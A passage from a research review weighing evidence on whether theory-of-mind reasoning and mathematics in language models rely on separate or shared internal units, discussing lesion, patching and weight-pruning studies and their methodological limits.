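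When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between their top neurons, it nearly recovered the four domains: language, and formal, physical and social reasoning. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.78. When the tasks were grouped by similarity of wording instead, the best of four measures scored 0.39. The same analysis of GPT-2 small, an early model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If the wording of the prompts alone produced the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 small too.

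Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the alternative version of the problem. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons swapped, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons swapped, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons swapped, its tasks |
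|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is close to the double dissociation that the modular view predicts, and on a far larger scale than the lesion experiments on ToM and arithmetic, which found signs of specialised units in only a few models. The evidence is weakest in the social row, where both differences are in the predicted direction but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

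It is also the row that matters most here, and its averages pool the effects of formal, physical and language neurons. Assuming that no pairing of domains raised accuracy on average, the table still limits how large the formal–social effects could be. Swapping the social neurons could have lowered accuracy on formal tasks by at most about 4 points, compared with 32 for the formal neurons, so mathematics, logic and code seem to depend very little on the neurons selected for social tasks. Swapping the formal neurons could have lowered accuracy on social tasks by anything from almost nothing to about 5 points, compared with 7.9 for the social neurons. The published averages are therefore consistent with a one-way dependence of social reasoning on formal reasoning.

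The size of the effects depends on the swap, which feeds the model misleading information. When Han and colleagues zeroed the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 within the formal domain and from 5.6 to 1.5 within the social domain. The pattern held, but a loss of 1.5 points is weak evidence for a social module.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to false beliefs. In the social task closest to testing them, out of nine, a character called Ali sees a candle in a bakery, and the model has to say whether he believes or doubts that it is there. The model never has to distinguish his belief from the facts. The other social tasks concern goals, emotions, relationships and norms.

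The method is also limited because it scores neurons only at the last token before the answer and leaves out the attention layers. If a model encodes early in a story who was in the room when an object moved, the method won't select the neurons that do this, even if the model also uses them for arithmetic. Some of the selected neurons may just help to produce a type of answer, such as a number or an emotion word. Sums written in digits and sums written in words do share neurons, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively, since both have numbers as answers.

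Han and colleagues also offer a reason why modules should emerge. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require eliminating suspects by deduction, attributing motives and working out the path of a bullet, all from the same text. If the same neurons did all three jobs, their signals could interfere with each other, and a training update that improved one kind of reasoning would disturb the others. Separate neurons avoid both problems. Because nothing in a model's training penalises active neurons, the need to save energy can't explain its modules, though it might explain those in brains.

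The argument is plausible but falls slightly short of showing that the substrates are separate. Signals don't collide if they are distinguishable, and a model can keep them distinguishable by using different patterns of activity across the same neurons.

### Deleting mathematics and sparing the rest

If mathematics has a substrate of its own, it should be possible to remove mathematics and leave other abilities intact, a prospect that also interests people who want to remove dangerous capabilities. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, come close to doing this. They work with individual weights, the learned numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs, rather than with units or neurons. For each weight they compute

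$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how large its input is over the tokens of a text. A weight of 0.02 whose input has a size of 50 scores 1.0, and so outranks a weight of 0.5 whose input has a size of 1. The researchers add up the scores over 500 mathematics problems and, separately, over 500 questions from a test of something else. In each layer they list the top few percent of weights for each test, then keep only those on the mathematics list that are missing from the other.

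The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The other questions came from RACE, which tests reading comprehension, or MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The filtering step proved essential. When the researchers zeroed every weight on the mathematics list, all five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, lost their other abilities along with mathematics. When they zeroed only the weights left after filtering, mathematics was again practically gone, but RACE and MMLU scores fell about as much as they did after zeroing the same number of random weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the weights left after filtering made up less than 2% of the model and were spread fairly evenly over its blocks.

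Making these weights slightly larger had the opposite effect. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model, raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points without noticeably changing RACE or MMLU scores. A similar adjustment also raised scores on MATH, the benchmark from the lesion experiments. These gains are useful evidence because far fewer changes improve an ability than break it. However, enlarging random weights also helped some models, which weakens this evidence somewhat.

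The selection is also stable, since two random samples of 100 or more problems gave lists that agreed on roughly 95% of the weights. The weights chosen with GSM8K also mattered for three other sets of mathematics problems not used in the selection. One of these, MathQA, is multiple-choice, which makes it less likely that the deletion merely stopped the models from writing out long solutions.

None of the tests measured ToM. Besides mathematics, the researchers tested everyday physical knowledge, plausible continuations of a scene, ambiguous pronouns, ordinary text prediction and dialogue. The dialogue test, MuTual, is the closest to a social test, and scores on it did not fall no matter what the researchers deleted. Christ and colleagues think the models were guessing from the start, which would explain why. So the experiment shows that models can lose mathematics and keep much of their general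 reading ability, but it doesn't show whether they could still answer ToM questions.

That gap matters because some of the filtered weights may help track who has what in a word problem. Deleting those weights could harm false-belief reasoning even though RACE scores stay roughly the same. Running ToMi on the pruned models would be an easy way to test this.

The filter also limits what the result can show about sharing, because it removes any weight that ranks high for both tests. The weights that remain will therefore look specific to mathematics. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the method worked best with the top 15% of weights, only between a tenth and a sixth of the mathematics list remained. Some of the discarded weights probably rank high for any text, because they take input from outlier units. Others may contribute to reasoning that mathematics and reading have in common. The result therefore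 supports a modest form of the separate-substrates view, in which mathematics needs some weights that reading comprehension hardly uses, as well as many that both use.

Christ and colleagues also tried eight list lengths, from 0.01% to 15%, and report the one that worked best for each model, which makes the separation look somewhat cleaner than a length fixed in advance would have. They did not try the reverse, deleting weights specific to reading or to social reasoning, so they have at most half of a double dissociation.

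### Modules by design

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) build modules into a model instead of looking for them in a finished one. They divide the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, alternative sub-networks that can each process a token. The experts correspond to brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router assigns tokens to experts, and further training in a three-stage curriculum pushes the experts towards their intended roles.

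AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the experts do specialise. Removing the language expert lowered performance on all the tests, while removing a reasoning expert lowered it most on tests in that expert's own domain. The researchers can also change the model's behaviour while it runs by steering which experts it uses. The model still equals or beats comparable undivided models on GSM8K, on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, and on CogBench, which compares models' behaviour with people's.

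The good scores matter most for the question of separate substrates because they suggest that a model can separate reasoning about minds from reasoning about numbers without getting worse at either. But AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the model a social expert and a logic expert and trained it to use them differently, so finding afterwards that the experts differ shows that the training succeeded. It doesn't show whether an ordinary model separates the two abilities, since ordinary training rewards only good predictions and a shared solution may be just as good.

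Even the claim that the social expert is a ToM module needs more support. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localizers from the lesion experiments to their divided model. The arithmetic localizer mostly picked out units in the logic expert, as it should. The false-belief localizer did not pick out units in the social expert, which they attribute to the localizer's small number of stories. They may well be right, but the social expert might instead handle text about people and relationships while the model tracks false beliefs somewhere else. Results on GSM8K, BBH and CogBench can't show which explanation is correct, since none of these benchmarks is a false-belief test.

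Many current LLMs have experts without assigned roles, because a router that sends each token to only a few experts saves computation. If modularity emerged readily, such models would be a natural place to find it. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examines Command A+, a Cohere model with 128 experts, eight of which process any given token along with one that is always active. The researchers recorded where the router sent different kinds of text, fixed their grouping in advance, and then disabled experts to see what the model lost. They found that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves", in the words of the title. A router can evidently send different kinds of text to different experts without the model depending on those experts for the corresponding abilities. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, because each expert contains many neurons, and specialised neurons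 could be scattered across all the experts. But it is evidence against the idea that large modules appear wherever the architecture allows them.

### Theory of mind without claims to a mind

The most recent argument for separation concerns ToM and the attribution of mental states to oneself, which in people is part of ToM. Developers have trained many chatbots to deny having a mind, as part of fine-tuning meant to make them safe. Given the link in people, one might expect this training to make the models worse at reasoning about other minds.

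*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) tests this by disabling models' safety mechanisms and comparing their internal representations. The models then attributed minds to themselves and to technological artefacts more readily, but these attributions were separable from ToM in both behaviour and internal representations. In a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), disabling the safety mechanisms raised the models' attribution of mind to themselves from 2.17 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10, without significantly impairing ToM. Adding a vector that makes a model more likely to agree that it is conscious raised the score further, to 7.04.

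ToM could be separable from self-attribution without being separable from mathematics. A supporter of separate substrates could argue that if ToM is separable from an ability as closely related as self-attribution, it should be more easily separable from algebra. But suppose ToM depends on units 1 to 100 and self-attribution on units 101 to 200. Disabling the second group will spare ToM whether mathematics depends on units 1 to 100 or on units 201 to 300.

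Self-attribution is also fairly easy to separate from theory of mind. Whether a chatbot says it is conscious depends largely on what its developers trained it to say, and they can change that without changing the parts of the model that work out what a character believes. Mathematics and false-belief tasks may overlap more, since both require the model to hold information from earlier in a text and derive an answer from it. Finding no significant impairment is also weaker evidence than showing that any impairment must be small, particularly when the follow-up tested only three instruction-tuned models.

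## The case that the two abilities share a substrate

To answer either a ToM question about Julia's ice-cream van or a math word problem about a woman's eggs, the model has to track which thing is where or belongs to whom (entity tracking), hold on to earlier parts of the text while it reads later ones (a form of working memory), and pick one answer over the alternatives. According to the general-machinery hypothesis, the parts of the model that do this work matter for both ToM and mathematics, even if each ability also has parts of its own.

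This hypothesis is weaker than the shared view defined earlier, which holds that both abilities depend on the same small set of units. It fits the finding by Christ and colleagues that mathematics needs some weights that reading comprehension hardly uses, because those weights could work alongside general ones. The hypothesis could also be true simply because ToM and mathematics questions both need the model's language units. To learn anything about reasoning, researchers have to show that the shared parts matter more for ToM and mathematics than for ordinary reading.

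### Beliefs and photographs in one model

Some of the most direct support comes from an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), which studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with sets of prompts that varied a character's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation still matched the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was a belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation is out of date.

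If other models work the same way, this might explain why the false-belief lesions had so little effect. Units that carry the output of Sahin's heads would respond about equally to belief and photograph stories, so the localizer would not select them, even though the model needs them for every false-belief question.

The implications for mathematics are less clear. A word problem in which someone gives away half of her eggs also has an earlier state that no longer holds, but a sum with no story does not. Sahin's abstract mentions no mathematical task, and the thesis covers only one model.

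### Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same parts for ToM and for pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, such as recognising irony when a man stuck in traffic says he'll be early. Their results also bear on the general-machinery hypothesis because they tested what else a model loses when it loses its ToM units.

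They first scored 48 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of ToM questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. The models' average scores in the two domains correlated at r = 0.68. ToM scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language tests did, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another.

Their third behavioural result is weaker. After adjusting for each model's family, size and training, they found no credible difference in accuracy between the two domains (−0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.74 to 0.67). If these figures are on the log-odds scale, as is normal for such regressions, the interval allows a gap of about 15 percentage points in either direction for a model that scores 60%. A model can also be equally accurate in two domains without using any of the same internal parts for both.

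### Four localizer suites

For their lesion experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write stimuli modelled on ones neuroscientists had used in brain-scanning studies. They made 100 for each of 14 conditions, or 1,400 in all, and grouped them into four suites. The false-belief localizer in the earlier lesion experiments had 20 stimuli.

| Suite | Stimuli about mental states | Control stimuli |
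|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires | Outdated photographs and records; descriptions of people; descriptions of things; mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | Deceitful remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | What a player in a game about money believes | How the same game turns out |
| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly puts another person in danger | Someone comes to harm by accident |

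They built eight localizers from these suites. The five simple ones, one for each of the four suites and one for all four together, compare all the mental-state stimuli with all the controls. The three conjunctive ones compare each mental-state condition with each control condition separately and score a unit by its lowest t, so a unit with one large difference still scores low if it fails another comparison. One conjunctive localizer uses LatentBeliefs, one uses CommunicativeIntent, and the third combines them.

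The researchers recorded each unit's activation at the last token before the answer, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had averaged it over the whole story. They selected only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the model's units. The selections were fairly stable. With the simple localizers, the chosen units still distinguished stimuli that were not used to select them in at least eight of ten splits.

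As a control, Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the same number of units with t closest to zero. Unlike the bottom units of Jamaa and colleagues, these respond about equally to both kinds of stimulus, which makes them a more natural control. However, Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked the "ToM units" by the absolute value of t, so by their description, a unit that responds less to mental states than to the control stimuli can also qualify.

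### Lesions in 20 models

They then lesioned 20 models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families and tested each on 19 to 24 sets of ToM and pragmatic questions that it could answer better than chance. The table gives their estimates, averaged over models and localizers. Positive numbers mean a loss of accuracy, or a larger loss.

| Prediction | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Supported? |
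|---|---|---|---|
| The ToM lesion lowers ToM scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | yes |
| It lowers them more than the control lesion does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | yes |
| The ToM lesion lowers pragmatic scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | yes |
| It lowers them more than the control lesion does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | yes |
| The ToM lesion does not lower general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | yes, no credible loss |
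| It lowers pragmatic scores more than general language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | no |

If these are log-odds, a loss of 0.25 takes a model from 70% to about 64.5%. The ToM lesion reduced ToM performance by only 0.06 more than the control lesion did, which on that scale is little more than one percentage point. Zeroing units that did not respond to mental states in particular therefore did about three-quarters as much harm to ToM.

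The failed prediction matters a good deal for the general-machinery hypothesis because, if the lesion harmed pragmatic reasoning no more than grammar, ToM and pragmatics might share only what any reading requires. The estimate is in the predicted direction, but the interval includes zero. The finding of no credible loss in general language is also weak evidence that general language was spared, because its interval extends to 0.35, more than the estimated loss in ToM. Two language tests were probably too few to measure this well.

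The averages also hide large differences between localizers:

| Localizer | ToM loss beyond control lesion | Pragmatic loss beyond control lesion | General language loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs, simple | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
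| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent combined, conjunctive | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
| All four suites, simple | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| MoralIntent, simple | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
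| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |

Only the first three localizers produced the results the researchers predicted, and GameBeliefs accounts for nearly all of the average effect. Without it, the mean advantage of the ToM lesion over the control lesion drops below 0.01 for both ToM and pragmatics. GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose lesion credibly lowered general language scores.

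In one GameBeliefs story, Ben rejects an offer of one euro. The mental-state question asks what he believes about the player who made the offer, and the control question asks whether he will now have one euro or none. Because units could qualify by responding more to either question, some of these "ToM units" may respond to amounts of money. This might mean that units for quantities matter for ToM, which would fit with the larger harm to ToM from arithmetic-selected units. But Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test mathematics, so their results can't show whether any of these lesions affects even simple sums.

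### Entity tracking and analogies

In an exploratory analysis of 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested two more general abilities. For entity tracking, the model reads a description of several numbered boxes and completes a statement about what one of them contains. For analogical reasoning, it completes pairs of words (clothing is to jacket as bird is to pigeon or dog?) or decides which of two stories better matches a third.

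With most of the localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, the ToM lesion harmed entity tracking more than anything else, including ToM itself. Its effect on analogies was smaller or inconsistent, which suggests that the lesion did not simply make the models worse at everything. The researchers suggest that ToM and pragmatic reasoning may both rely on entity tracking.

Part of this result could have less interesting explanations. The example prompt has seven possible answers, one per box, so guessing gets about 14%, compared with 50% on a word analogy with two options. Accuracy can therefore drop further on entity tracking. The design of the simple LatentBeliefs localizer may also lead it to select entity-tracking units, since three of its four control conditions involve no outdated state of affairs. This second explanation doesn't apply to GameBeliefs, which uses the same stories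 in both conditions, but the GameBeliefs lesion also damaged general language. The paper plots the effects on entity tracking and analogies without giving estimates or intervals for them.

This is still the study's most suggestive result for the general-machinery hypothesis. Word problems plausibly require entity tracking. If the same units support entity tracking in word problems, lesioning them should lower scores on those problems while leaving scores on bare sums mostly unchanged.

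### Sensitive weights and word positions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, also found that damaging ToM damages more general abilities, but they changed weights instead of zeroing units. They wrote ToM stories in the same format as their test and measured how sensitive the model's answer was to each weight:

$$\hat{F}_{ii} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{k,i}^2$$

Here $g_{k,i}$ is the gradient, the rate at which the model's error on story $k$ changes with weight $i$, and $n$ is the number of stories. If a weight has gradients of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 on three stories, its score is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. Squaring the gradients stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out.

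The researchers selected the highest-scoring weights in each matrix, excluded any that also scored highly on ordinary web text, and set the remaining selected weights to the average value of the other weights in the matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed at most about 32,000 of 8 billion weights.

In one type of test story, a character reads a misleading label on a closed bag. In the other, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Each type also had versions in which the character knows the truth. The average score across 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, calculated from the published results, fell from 57.2% to 45.6%. Changing random weights had almost no effect.

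This drop looks more like the loss of a general ability than of ToM. Scores fell by about a fifth both on false-belief questions (from 40.9% to 32.2%) and on questions about characters with true beliefs (from 62.7% to 50.0%). If the weights had mattered only for separating a character's belief from the facts, scores on the true-belief questions should have fallen much less.

The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried 25 numbers of weights for each model and reported the one that harmed ToM most. Random weights are also a weak control, since most weights matter little for any task. Weights chosen in the same way for arithmetic would have been a better comparison, and would have shown whether the two sets overlap.

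The effect on other abilities varied. The models became much worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. They also lost accuracy on most of the 57 MMLU subjects, with larger losses in moral scenarios and logical fallacies, but their high-school mathematics scores fell less or even rose. This is evidence against shared machinery for ToM and mathematics, though perhaps not strong evidence. Models of similar size scored not far above chance on MATH in the earlier lesion experiments, and if these models were equally weak, their scores had little room to fall.

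Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way models represent word order. Most of the models they tested use rotary position embedding (RoPE). When an attention layer compares two tokens, it uses a query vector for one and a key vector for the other. RoPE splits these vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

$$\theta(p,m) = p \cdot \left(\frac{1}{50000}\right)^{2m/d_h}$$

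In this formula, $p$ is the token's position, $m$ is the index of the pair, and $d_h$ is the length of the vector. The first pair turns by one radian per token. A pair halfway along the vector turns by about 0.0045 radians per token, so it takes roughly 1,400 tokens to complete a full turn. Activations in these models tend to be largest at a few of the slower frequencies, and the ToM-sensitive weights clustered at the same frequencies.

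Changing those weights also disturbed the attention sink, the tendency of many attention heads to direct spare attention to the first token of a text. At the positions where the sink moved, the angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. With the vectors' average lengths, this reduces the match between them by about a fifth. Attention that would have gone to the first token then goes to other tokens, and Wu and colleagues think this is why the models understand the text less well.

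If the researchers are right, ToM in these models depends on mechanisms for locating words, which mathematics would presumably need too. In Stevens Institute of Technology's announcement of the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, one of the researchers, Denghui Zhang, says that models use such patterns to form internal "beliefs".

The evidence for the last step is thin. The repetition test counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the output, so a model that repeated every word in the wrong order would get a perfect score. Jamba-1.5-Mini, the one model without RoPE, was poor at repeating long passages but scored 61.8% on the ToM test, above the average of the other 14. Changing its most sensitive weights raised its ToM score slightly, to 63.4%. Jamba differs from the other models in more than its position encoding, but its results suggest that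 a model can do fairly well on ToM stories without being able to repeat a long passage.

### Training on one ability and testing the other

If ToM and mathematics use the same machinery, training a model on one might improve the other. The cleanest test would be to train a model on mathematics alone and compare its ToM scores before and after. A less direct test is to compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, often by rewarding answers that a program can check. This training has greatly improved their mathematics, but it also includes code and other subjects, so any difference in ToM may not come from mathematics.

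Results from reasoning models are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better on ToM tasks than ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3. Limiting how long the reasoning models reasoned improved their scores, which suggests that habits useful for mathematics can hurt performance on ToM tasks. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models handled reworded or altered tasks better. They attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new form of ToM reasoning. The two findings are compatible, since a model can become more consistent without scoring higher on average on standard tests.

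Researchers have also trained models on social tasks and then tested them on mathematics. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning on ToM questions raised scores on a difficult ToM benchmark by about 40% but did not change scores on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. *MARO* (2026), by contrast, reports that models trained through simulated social interaction improved on GSM8K and another mathematics test, especially when the social setting was complex. Such interaction requires planning and strategy as well as ToM, so it is hard to tell which part of the training helped.

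Even consistent transfer would not show that the abilities share units, because training changes weights throughout a model. Training might teach the model to check its work or read the question more carefully, which could help with both kinds of task even if the model used separate units to work out Julia's belief and to add up the eggs.

Correlations between scores have a similar problem, because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Suppose a model's ToM and pragmatics scores each depend partly on its overall quality and partly on factors unrelated to the other score. If overall quality accounts for 68% of the variation in each score, the two will correlate at 0.68 whether or not the abilities share any units. Tsvilodub and colleagues partly address this by showing that ToM scores predict pragmatics scores better than language scores do. They did not compare ToM scores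 with mathematics scores, which might have predicted pragmatics scores just as well.

A lack of transfer is also weak evidence for separate substrates. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that improved greatly on the ToM benchmarks it was trained on but not on other ToM tests. It had apparently learned patterns specific to those benchmarks. If training on ToM can fail to improve ToM itself, its failure to improve mathematics is little evidence of which units the two abilities use.

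## The case that disabling units does not yet answer the question

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from disabling part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. Some researchers doubt that such experiments can settle the question yet. Disabling units can lower a false-belief score without affecting anything specific to beliefs, or leave the score unchanged even though the intact model relies on those units. Several of these doubts have at least partial answers, mostly from studies of grammar and language impairment rather than ToM.

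### What zeroing removes

Hanna and colleagues object that zeroing a unit can push a model into an abnormal state. Suppose a unit's activation is 5.2 on belief stories, 4.9 on photograph stories and about 5 on most other text. The activation differs by only 0.3 between the two kinds of story, but zeroing shifts it by about 5. Accuracy could therefore fall even though the unit carries almost no information about the task.

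The lesion experiments on ToM and arithmetic make this worse because the block outputs they zero are running totals. After block 20, a token's value at one coordinate is:

$$h_{20} = h_0 + \sum_{b=1}^{20}(a_b + f_b)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting value, and $a_b$ and $f_b$ are the amounts that the attention layer and the feed-forward layer of block $b$ add. If the total is 5.2 and block 20 added only 0.2, zeroing the unit also erases the 5.0 that was already there.

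For the same reason, two lesions with equal numbers of units can erase very different amounts. Zeroing a random 1% of units in Llama-3.1-8B affects about 1,130 of the 4,096 coordinates in at least one block. If a localizer selected units in runs, with the same coordinate in ten successive blocks, zeroing the same number of units would affect only about 130 coordinates. The random lesion would probably do more damage, which could hide a real effect of the localizer's units.

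A gentler way to disable a unit is mean replacement, which sets the unit to its average over many texts. This would change the unit in the first example by only 0.2 on a belief story. Hanna and colleagues consider mean replacement less harmful than zeroing, although the averages of many units together may still form a state the model never reaches. They prefer activation patching, the kind of swap that Han and colleagues made, which replaces a unit's activation with one from a run on a different input. An experimenter could run the story in which Julia misses the van's change of course, insert activations from a version in which she sees it, and check whether the answer changes from the lake to the town hall. Hanna and colleagues know of no similar technique for experiments that delete or alter weights.

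Patching could also miss the general mechanisms that supporters of a shared substrate are looking for. Both versions of Julia's story require the model to keep track of the van. Units that do this identically in both will have the same activations, so patching them changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without them. Zeroing them would show that they are necessary. Using both methods may therefore be better than abandoning zeroing.

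### Outlier units

Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer based on differences in activation is prone to select these outlier units because their activations are so large. If so, the damage from the language lesion might show only that the lesion included outliers.

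Part of this objection fails because Welch's t doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. Multiplying them all by 20 multiplies both the difference between the unit's means and the denominator by 20, so t stays the same. Large activations alone therefore don't put a unit on the list. An outlier can still get onto it by responding to something that differs between the stimulus sets, such as text length, and disabling a single outlier may be enough to cause serious damage.

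Random lesions can hit outliers too. If one coordinate is an outlier in 30 of a model's 32 blocks, a random 1% of units will include at least one of those 30 outliers about 26% of the time. With three random draws, the chance that at least one includes an outlier is about 60%. The resulting damage could make a real ToM lesion look harmless by comparison.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested whether some units rank highly whatever the contrast. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 points of English grammar. They took only the grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", then split the relabelled data in two and ran the localizer on each part. The two resulting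 lists of units had 1.03% in common, against 1.00% expected by chance. With the correct labels, two lists for the same point of grammar had between 63% and 95% in common.

This is good evidence against the claim that any contrast will select the outliers. It doesn't rule out that the ToM localizer selects them, because its two kinds of story differ in more than one way. Excluding known outliers from every lesion, including the random ones, would remove most of the remaining doubt.

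### What the lowest t-values mean

The "bottom" units in the experiment by Jamaa and colleagues probably respond more to the control stimuli than to the belief stories, although the researchers describe them as the least active. For example, a unit that averages 0.50 on ten belief stories and 0.80 on ten photograph stories, with a variance of 0.01 on each, has a t of −6.7 and ranks near the bottom. A unit that is inactive throughout averages near zero on both and usually has a t near zero, so it ranks in the middle.

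Negative activations complicate this further. A unit that averages −0.9 on belief stories and −0.2 on photograph stories, again with variances of 0.01, has a t of −15.7, so it also ranks at the bottom even though it responds far more strongly to beliefs, judged by the size of its activation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before computing t, which would give this unit +15.7.

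All this is an inference from the published formula, and the experiment's code may treat signs differently. If the inference is right, the bottom lesions disabled a second set of responsive units instead of a control set. The extra harm they did on MATH would then show only that the direction of a unit's preference is a poor guide to its importance. Units with t near zero, which Tsvilodub and colleagues used, make a better control. Even with this correction, the results don't show that the top units are especially important, because disabling them did no significantly greater harm than disabling random ones.

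### Few stories and unequal wording

Ten stories of each kind are too few for a localizer to find most units reliably. A unit whose responses to the two kinds differ by half a standard deviation has an expected t of about 1.1 and roughly one chance in ten of exceeding 2.5, the level that 1% of units reach by chance.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found high agreement between lists of units that were each based on 500 sentence pairs. When they made five lists from 200 pairs each, between 21% and 84% of the units appeared on all five, depending on the point of grammar. They also tried a different grammar benchmark, with only 20 pairs in each half. The lists from its two halves agreed with each other even less than the list from the whole benchmark agreed with BLiMP's, which the researchers attribute to the small number of pairs. Jamaa and colleagues don't report such a test. Their stories could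 easily be split into two sets of five, but the two resulting lists would probably agree poorly.

Adding stimuli does not help if the two kinds differ in some irrelevant way, because the localizer will then find that difference more reliably. False-belief stories mention people and what they think, while hard sums contain longer numbers than easy ones. The pairs in BLiMP match much more closely, but the units they select might still respond to any unexpected word. To check, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact. The units this contrast selected shared 13% with the units for agreement ("the dogs bark", not "the dogs barks"). Units for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% with one another. The researchers conclude that agreement units respond mainly to grammar, but the lowest overlap between kinds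 of agreement is only two percentage points higher than 13%.

A closer contrast for ToM would use pairs of stories that differ only in whether Julia sees the van turn. For arithmetic, one prompt could ask the model to add 151 and 192, and the other could ask it to repeat the first number. But Julia has a belief in both versions of her story, so units that attribute beliefs, whether true or false, would cancel out.

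### Telling general damage from selective harm

A lesion could also make ToM and mathematics look alike by damaging a step that both tests require but that is part of neither ability, such as choosing a letter in the tests by Jamaa and colleagues. Even intact models can fail on format. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-2-13B-chat, when asked to repeat the word "breakfast", answered "Sure! Breakfast." and got no credit because scoring required an exact match. Asking a lesioned model which letter stands next to the word "lake" would show whether it can still match a word to its letter.

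The example below uses invented numbers to show how a grammar test can help distinguish general damage from selective harm. Guessing gives 50% on the ToM and grammar tests and 25% on the arithmetic test.

| Invented model | Lesion | ToM | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | random units | 78 | 81 | 90 |
| General damage | ToM units | 71 | 67 | 80 |
| General damage | arithmetic units | 64 | 53 | 70 |
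| Separate units | ToM units | 64 | 80 | 89 |
| Separate units | arithmetic units | 77 | 53 | 89 |
| Shared units | ToM units | 64 | 53 | 89 |
| Shared units | arithmetic units | 64 | 53 | 89 |

To compare tests with different guessing rates, we can calculate what share of the above-chance accuracy a lesion removes:

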